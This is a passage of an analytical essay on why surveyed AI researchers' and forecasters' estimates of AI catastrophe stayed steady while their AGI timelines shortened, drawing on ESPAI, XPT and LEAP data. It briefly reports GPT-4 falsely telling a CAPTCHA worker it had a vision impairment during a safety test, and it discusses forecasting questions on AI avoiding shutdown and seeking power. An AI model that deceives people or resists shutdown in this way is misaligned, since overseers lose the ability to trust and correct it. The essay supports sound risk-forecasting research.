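| Alignment is hard | 36% | 36% | 1 | 20% | 20% |

She has changed her mind a lot about the date and not at all about the danger, and she has made no mistake.

The ratio of 1 depends on her seeing no connection between when AGI arrives and whether alignment fails. If she thinks developers need time, she might give alignment a 30% chance of failing if AGI is near and 15% if it is far. Her overall estimate that alignment fails then rises only four points, from 21% to 25%, when her probability that AGI is near rises by 27 points.

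The distinction between AI timelines and AI risk predates ChatGPT. In a 2017 Slate Star Codex post about the first ESPAI, Scott Alexander pointed out that a person can expect AI very soon and think it perfectly safe, or expect it much later and want preparations to begin at once. He also cited earlier research that had found only a modest correlation between short timelines and high estimates of risk.

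There is good evidence that the capability news surprised forecasters. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran an experiment in which people forecast AI scores on standard tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems. Sarma and colleagues report that experts and superforecasters both guessed too low, and that the true scores fell far out in the tail of their predictions. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still guessed too low. Forecasters this surprised should revise their model of how fast AI improves, but a score on a mathematics test doesn't measure whether an AI does what people intend.

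### What ESPAI respondents said about alignment

In ESPAI, respondents read the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, which is that a powerful system may do exactly what it was asked and still produce something nobody wanted. They then rated how hard this problem is compared with other problems in AI. The table shows these ratings alongside their answers about what would follow HLMI. The 2016 alignment figures come from Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, who ran that round.

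| ESPAI answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Explosive progress within two years of HLMI (median) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| AI vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI (median) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within thirty years of HLMI (median) | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct (median) | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
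| Alignment is harder or much harder than other AI problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| Alignment is a very important problem, or among the most important | 39% | 58% | 54% |

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do nearly all research, and the resulting feedback loop makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents' views on the argument that this would happen, and on what follows high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) generally, were about the same before and after ChatGPT.

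The answers about difficulty are more telling because they did change, but not when the forecasts of HLMI did. The share of researchers who thought alignment harder than other problems rose by 24 points between 2016 and 2022, when the forecast date for HLMI hardly moved, and stayed the same in 2023, when the date jumped. If researchers took capability news as news about alignment, the difficulty answers should have jumped in 2023 too. The rise had already appeared in the survey that AI Impacts closed on 3 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT's release.

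Other answers also changed little between 2022 and 2023. The share of respondents who thought people's concerns about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research fell from 59% to 55%, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025). The share who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, so most of that rise also came before the chatbots.

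These figures could miss changes in opinion. The difficulty question is relative, so if ChatGPT made every problem in AI look easier, alignment included, the ranking would stay the same even though respondents had become more hopeful. The answer categories are also wide. The median on the intelligence-explosion argument stayed in the 41–60% band from 2016 to 2022, while the share calling the argument "likely" rose from 17% to 26% and the share calling it "quite likely" fell from 12% to 7%. In 2022, only 263 people answered the neighbouring question on safety research. If about as many answered the one on difficulty, the 57% figure could be off by about six points either way, and a small change in 2023 could have gone unnoticed.

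Some researchers may also not have connected capability with alignment because they knew little about alignment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many had encountered few of the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with the ideas were least worried about catastrophe. A researcher who has never thought much about alignment can't judge whether GPT-4 is evidence about it. Their forecast stays the same because they haven't worked out a likelihood ratio, but in a survey it looks the same as the forecast of someone who concluded that the ratio is 1.

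### Good news and bad news

The rival account is that the events of 2022 and 2023 did provide evidence about alignment, but in both directions. Suppose one piece of news halves a forecaster's odds that alignment is hard and another doubles them. The likelihood ratios, 0.5 and 2, multiply to 1, so her odds end up where they began.

Language models reassured some researchers because they seem to understand what people want. Researchers used to worry about a powerful system that pursued a crude goal with no grasp of human values, and AI trained from scratch to win games looked like that kind of system. A few days after ChatGPT came out, Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, published his reasons for optimism. One was that the path to AGI now seemed to go through language models, which learn a lot about human values from text. ChatGPT was itself partly a product of alignment research,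 because OpenAI had used people's ratings of its answers to train it to follow instructions. Some people who came to expect AGI sooner also worried less, because they thought it more likely that engineers could get a machine to work out what people mean by "good" before it was independent enough to deceive anyone.

An AI can understand what people want without being disposed to do it. OpenAI's documentation describes a safety test before GPT-4's release in which the model asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, although it plainly understood what the worker wanted to know.

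Competition was the other piece of bad news. Grace and colleagues list ChatGPT, GPT-4 and rival chatbots from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic among the events of the year before the 2023 survey. A company in a race has less time for safety work, however easy the technical problem is. Leike's career has included both good and bad news. When he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

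The best-known person to become more worried is Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years or more away. He described changing his mind about the date, so he is a poor example of someone who learned that alignment is harder.

More recent research is more clearly about alignment, and its results are mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, an encouraging result because the training didn't resemble the test. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. In *Interpretability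 team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey, also of Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Unlike benchmark scores, these results should change beliefs about alignment in one direction or the other, but they came three years too late to affect the 2023 survey.

### Looking for evidence that would change minds

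The Forecasting Research Institute has studied which future events would change people's estimates of the risk. Its adversarial collaboration brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in effective altruism.

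Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, and the concerned group spent 31. Their main task was to find cruxes, short-term questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 as much as possible. Most of the questions had to have an answer by 2030. For each one, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and what the risk would be after each answer. A useful question therefore has to be uncertain as well as important. For example, someone who puts the risk at 25% might think a question has a 20% chance of a "yes", and that a "yes" would cut the risk to 6.2% while a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. By the institute's measure, such a question is worth 5% to 10% as much as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half the participants in each group had a question worth that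 much.

No question did much to bring the groups together. The best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find by 2030 that an AI could operate on its own, including by avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5%. This question concerned a dangerous ability, so even the most relevant kind of capability news would leave nearly all of the disagreement in place.

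The groups' different expectations for the years to 2030 explained little of their disagreement. Only one of their four main disagreements about the longer run was about dates, namely how long AI would take to become far better than people in every relevant domain. The others were how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

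When the institute asked about the next thousand years, counting extinction, large falls in population and very low human well-being, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Their estimates for this century, under a narrower definition, had differed by a factor of more than 160. Much of the sceptics' confidence about this century may come from expecting the danger later, but the longer horizon and the broader definition were introduced together, so it's impossible to tell how much each contributed.

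Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4. This is direct evidence that the 2023 news could lower a risk estimate without providing any information about the technical problem. GPT-4's release suggested both that AGI was closer and that governments would take it more seriously.

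For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of these alongside the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The ratings below show the percentage of their uncertainty about extinction that each answer would be expected to remove.

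| Question | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes or free movement | 3.55% |
| Developers must disable a costly AI that seeks power | 1.59% |
| Researchers succeed at "superalignment" (from the platforms) | 0.28% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence (from the platforms) | 0.14% |

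These superforecasters rated learning whether AI had matched human intelligence about one forty-fifth as informative as learning whether it had killed many people. That fits the idea that capability news is weak evidence about danger. But they rated the alignment question almost as low, which suggests they were waiting for actual harm rather than news about alignment. The experts put more weight on alignment, and one of the questions they found most informative was whether there would still be no aligned AGI by 2070.

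A low rating can also mean that a forecaster already felt sure of the answer, since a nearly certain event can't be much of a surprise. There were only eight raters, and they spent at most a minute on each question, so the small differences between ratings mean little, though the 45-fold difference is harder to dismiss.

The study also found that 48% of the questions from forecasting platforms were about the speed of AI progress and 12% were about alignment. Among the questions that came out of the interviews, the shares were 36% and 20%. Someone who follows AI through forecasting platforms therefore learns a lot about how fast it is improving but fairly little about whether people can control it.

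### Whether better forecasters of AI see more risk

If capability and danger were closely connected, people who predicted AI progress well might be expected to hold distinctive views about risk. The XPT offers a way to check, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Four of those were about AI benchmarks, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned in 2022 to what actually happened:

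| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Dividing the averages gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, so an observer who found the two groups' views of AI progress equally credible in 2022 should now favour the experts by roughly 2.5 to 1, based on one typical result. All four results together justify favouring the experts more strongly, but much less strongly than four independent results would, because the same advances in language models contributed to all four.

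The experts also gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 12% chance, against the superforecasters' 2.13%, so the group that did better on the AI benchmarks was the more worried one. That is not enough reason to move the risk estimates of 2022 towards 12%, because the experts expected fast change in other fields too, and were wrong there. They forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

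The institute found correlations close to zero between individuals' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks, and none was statistically significant. This would be expected if skill at short-range forecasting carried no information about those risks. But the accuracy scores cover topics from bioweapons to the price of hydrogen, so they can't show whether the people who forecast AI most accurately were more or less worried than the rest.

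LEAP could provide that narrower test. In late 2025 the median expert on the panel predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hardest problems on a programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader thought the jump was less impressive than it looked, because the test had only 15 problems and the four best earlier models had together solved three of them, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The institute wants to identify the panelists who were most accurate on such questions and see what they believe about other topics. If their views on risk span the same range as everyone else's, that would be much stronger evidence that knowing about capability doesn't settle questions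 about danger.

### Telling no bearing from offsetting effects

Both accounts predict a steady median, so the median can't distinguish between them. The spread of answers might, because opinions should have moved apart if the news reassured some researchers and alarmed others. But the spread barely changed between 2022 and 2023. The standard deviation went from 22.1 to 23 points on the main extinction question and from 26.2 to 26 on the question about losing control.

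This test is too weak to be much use because opinions were so far apart to begin with. Suppose a quarter of respondents started below 1% and a quarter above 20%, with a median of 5%, which is close to the real distribution. If half of them then doubled their odds and the other half halved them, the median would stay at about 5% and the upper quartile would rise from 20% to about 21%. Nobody could detect that change with 149 answers in the first year, so many researchers could have doubled or halved their odds without visibly affecting the published figures.

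In 2022 AI Impacts wrote again to everyone who had answered the 2016 survey or a similar one from 2019, so that it could compare individuals' answers over time. Repeating this after ChatGPT would show whether individual forecasts of catastrophe had stayed the same or whether increases and decreases had cancelled out.

Questions about the separate parts of the problem would also help, since offsetting news should change answers about the parts even when it leaves the overall estimate unchanged. The only such question ESPAI has asked throughout is about difficulty, and the answers count against offsetting. If language models had reassured many researchers about the technical problem, fewer should have called it hard in 2023, but the share was still 57%. The share who called it "much harder" than other problems fell from 26% to 21%, while the share who called it "harder" rose by the same five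 points. ESPAI's questions about whether future systems would seek power or explain their decisions truthfully would have been even better, but Grace and colleagues introduced them only in 2023.

The mean chance that ESPAI respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. This is the only sign in ESPAI that some respondents may have found the news reassuring, and it is weak evidence because the 2016 mean was also 9%, so the 2022 figure may have been unusually high.

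Judging by the data, the typical ESPAI respondent probably did not treat news about capability as news about alignment, though many of these researchers may never have considered the connection. People who work on AI risk did treat the events of 2023 as relevant, and their recorded reasons point in both directions. The reassuring reasons include governments' response and the models' behaviour, and the alarming ones include competition between companies. A steady estimate from this group would therefore be more likely than one from ESPAI respondents to hide offsetting changes of mind. This can't be checked, because no one has published a series of the group's estimates from before and after ChatGPT.

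## Whether forecasters stayed near earlier numbers

The median could also have stayed steady because respondents didn't consider the news and gave about the same number that they or other people had given before. People call this anchoring, but the word covers three habits, which would produce different patterns in the data.

| Habit | What it predicts | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia: keeping close to one's own earlier forecast | The same people change little, whatever happens in between. New respondents are unaffected. | Repeated forecasts by the same people, as in the XPT and LEAP |
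| Borrowing: repeating a figure someone else has published | Answers gather around well-known figures. People who have never seen the figures answer differently. | Respondents new to the subject, and surveys from before there was a figure to copy |
| Default answers: giving a round number that sounds right for something unlikely but serious | People who have hardly thought about the risk still give similar numbers. A new answer format changes the numbers a lot. | Experiments that vary the format |

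### Inertia

Forecasters repeating their earlier numbers can explain very little of ESPAI's stability, because AI Impacts draws a new sample each time. In 2022, 149 people answered the main extinction question. If all of them had given the same answer in 2023, they would have supplied 11% of that year's 1,321 answers. The real share must be much smaller, since about 15% of the researchers contacted took part and half of those received that version of the question.

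The XPT followed the same people from their first forecasts, made in private, to their last ones after months of argument. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, compares their first and last forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 and calls persuasion "largely a wash". The AI experts went from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start.

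The two groups did not come to agree, but the experts' median halved, from 6% to 3%. That is a bigger change than the fall in ESPAI's mean for an extremely bad outcome, and it happened while Metaculus users were bringing their AGI dates forward. Karger thinks that arguments from other participants may have caused it, or news that people were paying more attention to AI safety. About half the experts also dropped out, so the two medians may not describe the same people.

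Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the lack of agreement puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result will soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were, which may have made their own forecasts seem more ordinary than they were.

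Some participants blame the format instead. One, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recalled that feedback on a forecast often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the details were forgotten. Another commented on the blog Astral Codex Ten that only about a third of the group joined the discussion. The XPT is also better evidence of how forecasters respond to arguments than of how they respond to events. For example, a superforecaster who ignores a stranger's essay might still change a forecast in response to GPT-4.

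LEAP gives better evidence of whether forecasters responded to events, because its panelists rated AI's likely impact on the Technological Richter Scale twice, nine months apart. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters whose answers the Forecasting Research Institute matched, 74% stayed within one point of their first rating, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

The 74% figure can include large changes in opinion, because one point is a large difference on this scale. Credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8, so a panelist who went from expecting AI to matter as much as credit cards to expecting it to matter as much as electricity would count among the 74%. Among the same experts, the share who thought an electricity-sized impact the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The scale also counts good and bad impacts together. The institute had not yet repeated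 a question about AGI dates by that wave, so nobody can compare how far the same panelists moved on dates and on danger.

A much shorter experiment did use a risk question. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 people who heard an hour of talk and discussion at Harvard about whether superhuman AI would kill everyone. Afterwards 61% gave the same answer as before, 33% gave a higher one and 7% a lower one. Familiarity made a large difference:

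| Familiarity with the topic | People | Went up | Stayed | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

People who already knew the subject mostly kept their earlier numbers. This may be inertia, but it may also be good reasoning, since hearing a familiar argument again teaches them nothing. Newcomers may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, Soares, who is president of an institute that campaigns on this risk.

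Metaculus users can leave a forecast unchanged for years, and they have little reason to return to a question about 2100. But new users keep joining, so a steady median doesn't necessarily mean that anyone kept the same forecast. The weighted estimate of AI catastrophe doubled anyway, so any inertia did not stop it from rising.

### Why AGI dates moved anyway

If forecasters cling to their earlier numbers, they should have clung to their AGI dates as well as their catastrophe forecasts, but evidence about dates is much harder to ignore.

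News about AI capabilities arrives every few weeks, often as a test score. Forecasters on one of the Metaculus AGI questions have a list of tests they can cross off, and a researcher who sees AI write simple Python years ahead of forecast knows that the forecast was wrong. A 5% chance of extinction is harder to check, because every year without extinction is consistent with it and forecasters have not agreed on a list of steps towards catastrophe.

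Forecasters can also expect to be alive when someone checks their AGI date. For the XPT, the institute set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. It did not do the same for 2100 because, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, it is hard to make people care about $10 that depends on what happens in 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already described the field as one "with slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

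This makes inertia more plausible for risk than for dates, but doesn't show how much there was. ESPAI respondents get no feedback or reward for accuracy on either kind of answer, yet they still moved their HLMI date by thirteen years.

### Borrowed figures

Some forecasters do borrow from others. Karger described XPT debates in which an expert justified a forecast by citing the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. A participant who joined the tournament as a biology expert admitted on Astral Codex Ten that on the AI questions "I just went with what everyone else was predicting". Participants also received background material that included earlier expert estimates where these existed.

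The group figures don't look copied, though. Ord put the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10%. The XPT's AI experts started at 6% and ended at 3%, moving away from the best-known number in the field. (Ord's definition is broader than extinction, so some difference is to be expected.)

Copying is a more natural explanation for ESPAI, where new respondents could still repeat an old figure that was widely read. But the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in 2016, when there was no earlier round to copy. AI Impacts linked to past surveys in its later invitations, but it points out that the 2016 paper's abstract doesn't mention extinction and that the page on the 2022 survey mentions it only further down. Researchers who had published at the four venues added in 2023 were also less likely to know the earlier results, and including them changed the answers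 little.

The most useful evidence comes from respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, choosing answers such as "I can't remember thinking about this". Their median was 5%, the same as everyone's. They are the least likely to remember a survey result, so copying one probably explains little of the 5%. It is odd that people who had barely thought about the question gave the same number as everyone else, but they would if 5% were a default answer.

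### Default answers

Grace and colleagues' results by subgroup give this idea some support. On the question about the long-run effects of HLMI, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every group they list, including people in industry and academia, people who had studied in Asia or North America, and those who had thought more or less than others about the subject. The groups' medians for an outcome that was bad on balance ranged from 10% to 17.5%.

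On the direct extinction questions, however, the groups did differ. The median was 10% for those who had studied in Asia and 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. It was 9% for people who had thought about the subject a lot, against 5% for those who had thought about it little. As Grace and colleagues note, worry may lead people to think about the subject, so the 9% doesn't show that thinking raises the estimate. (They also report that 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. That can't be right if the same group's median on the same question was 5%, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake.)

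The wide spread of answers counts against any simple claim that respondents defaulted to 5%, because 5% was the middle of a broad range. The public doesn't treat 5% as a default either. Rethink Priorities (2024) summarises work in which Americans were asked about extinction from AI by 2100. Their most common answer was about 1%, and the median was around 15%.

A forecaster's default could also be personal. The Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Perhaps they started from a general sense of how fragile the world is and adjusted it for each question. One participant who lost interest in the tournament described how tedious it was to reword the same overall scepticism for each question. A forecast based on such an outlook would not change much when a company released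 a chatbot. But Karger points out that the risks may really be connected, in which case people who think one is high should think the others are high too.

### The odds experiment

The institute's public survey is the strongest evidence that the percentages people give can be only rough guides to what they believe. It first asked 912 college graduates for their estimates in the usual way. Their median estimates were a 2% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause. These fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates, and Karger wondered at first whether the tournament had been worth the trouble.

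The researchers went back to these respondents and showed them a list of events with known odds, including a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave their estimates as a "1-in-X" chance. The median was now 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause. The estimate for AI had been 2%, or 1 in 50, so it had fallen by a factor of 600,000.

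The second answers were not necessarily the true ones. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the lowest examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest that remained. They seem to have meant that the risk was as unlikely as anything on the list, which ranks the risk but doesn't estimate its probability. The experiment also changed the format and the examples at once. A commenter on the announcement suggested separating the two by giving low examples as percentages and ordinary ones as odds.

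Karger's other example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When asked on a *New York Times* podcast for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, Khan said she was optimistic and then gave about 15%. For someone who considers 15% optimistic, 5% might express even less concern.

Nobody had tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview in 2024. An employee of the institute expected it to matter less for them, because the experts had mostly formed their views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. But many ESPAI respondents had not formed views. Even if the effect were a thousand times weaker than it was on the public, it would reduce a 5% estimate to less than 0.01%.

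AI Impacts doubts that ESPAI's 5% stands for a tiny probability. A researcher who believed the chance was one in a million, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would most naturally enter 0 or 1. If 5% meant less than 1%, it is also hard to say what the many answers of 10% and 50% meant. And people who have thought a lot about the subject, and have presumably come across other unlikely events, give similar or somewhat higher numbers. These are good reasons to think that the typical respondent sees a real risk. They are weaker against the more modest claim that "5%" stands for anything between about 3% and 8%, which is enough to explain a steady median.

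### What rounding hides

Suppose 100 researchers each round their private estimate to the nearest of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and so on. At first, 35 answer below 5%, 25 answer 5%, and 40 answer 10% or more, which is close to the split on ESPAI's 100-year question. The private estimates of the 25 who answer 5% are spread evenly between 3.5% and 7.5%.

Then news arrives that makes everyone raise their private estimate by a fifth, so that 5% becomes 6%. About eight of the 25 were above 6.25%, so they are now above 7.5% and switch to answering 10%. Now 48 people answer 10% or more, and the median is still 5%, although all 100 researchers have become more worried.

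If a few more people had switched, the median would have doubled. ESPAI's results show how suddenly the median can jump. On the 100-year question, 41% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and the median was 5%. On the question about losing control of AI, 51% did, and the median was 10%.

The eight people who switched doubled their answers, which raises the mean but not the median. ESPAI's mean on the main extinction question hardly changed, but the 2022 figure is too uncertain to make that a strong test. If the true mean in 2022 was 13.5%, which is within the margin of error, a rise of a fifth would give the 16.2% found in 2023.

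The Harvard survey had a worse version of the same problem. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges to choose from, one of which ran from 5% to 20%, so a person who went from 6% to 19% during the evening would have counted as unchanged.

Given the shift in ESPAI's dates, the answer should have been little more than 6% at most, so a researcher would have written 5% whether they had calculated it carefully or not thought about it at all.

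### Whether sensitivity to wording explains stability

These numbers depend on how the questions are worded, but ESPAI used the same wording in 2022 and 2023, so they could still show a change, just as a biased scale still shows a change in weight. The effect of wording therefore doesn't make the numbers meaningless or explain why they didn't move.

Sensitivity to wording is not enough to keep forecasts near earlier numbers. Forecasts of dates depend on wording at least as obviously as the risk estimates do, yet they moved when the news changed and the wording stayed the same. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 round, the way a question was put affected the answers to every prediction question, even though the two versions were logically equivalent. In 2023, asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the date by 69 years.

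Identical wording does not guarantee a steady answer. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two surveys by Greenberg that asked more than 200 people each the same question about extinction. The median was 1% in one and 0.00001% in the other, which is 100,000 times lower. If ESPAI's respondents had been guessing that freely, its medians should have varied widely between rounds, but three different samples of researchers gave the same median. AI researchers as a group therefore seem to have a fairly stable view of this risk, even if they express it roughly.

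A researcher could have good grounds for leaving an estimate of catastrophe at 5%. The survey can't distinguish this researcher from one who wrote 5% out of habit, because AI Impacts collected the estimates but not the reasoning behind them. A better test would ask each respondent for the chance of AGI in each period, the risk if it arrives then, and a separate overall risk. If the total calculated from the parts rose from one year to the next while the overall figure stayed at 5%, that would be good evidence that respondents were giving a default answer. Asking a random half of the sample for odds instead of a percentage would show how much the 5% depends on the question's format.

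On present evidence, default answers and rounding could have hidden a rise of about a fifth in ESPAI's estimates, which is roughly the largest rise that the shift to earlier AGI dates would justify. They could not have hidden a doubling like the one on Metaculus, which would have raised the median from 5% to 10%. Inertia in the strict sense may have kept XPT participants' forecasts apart, but it has almost nothing to do with ESPAI. Staying near earlier numbers also cannot explain why the mean estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell.
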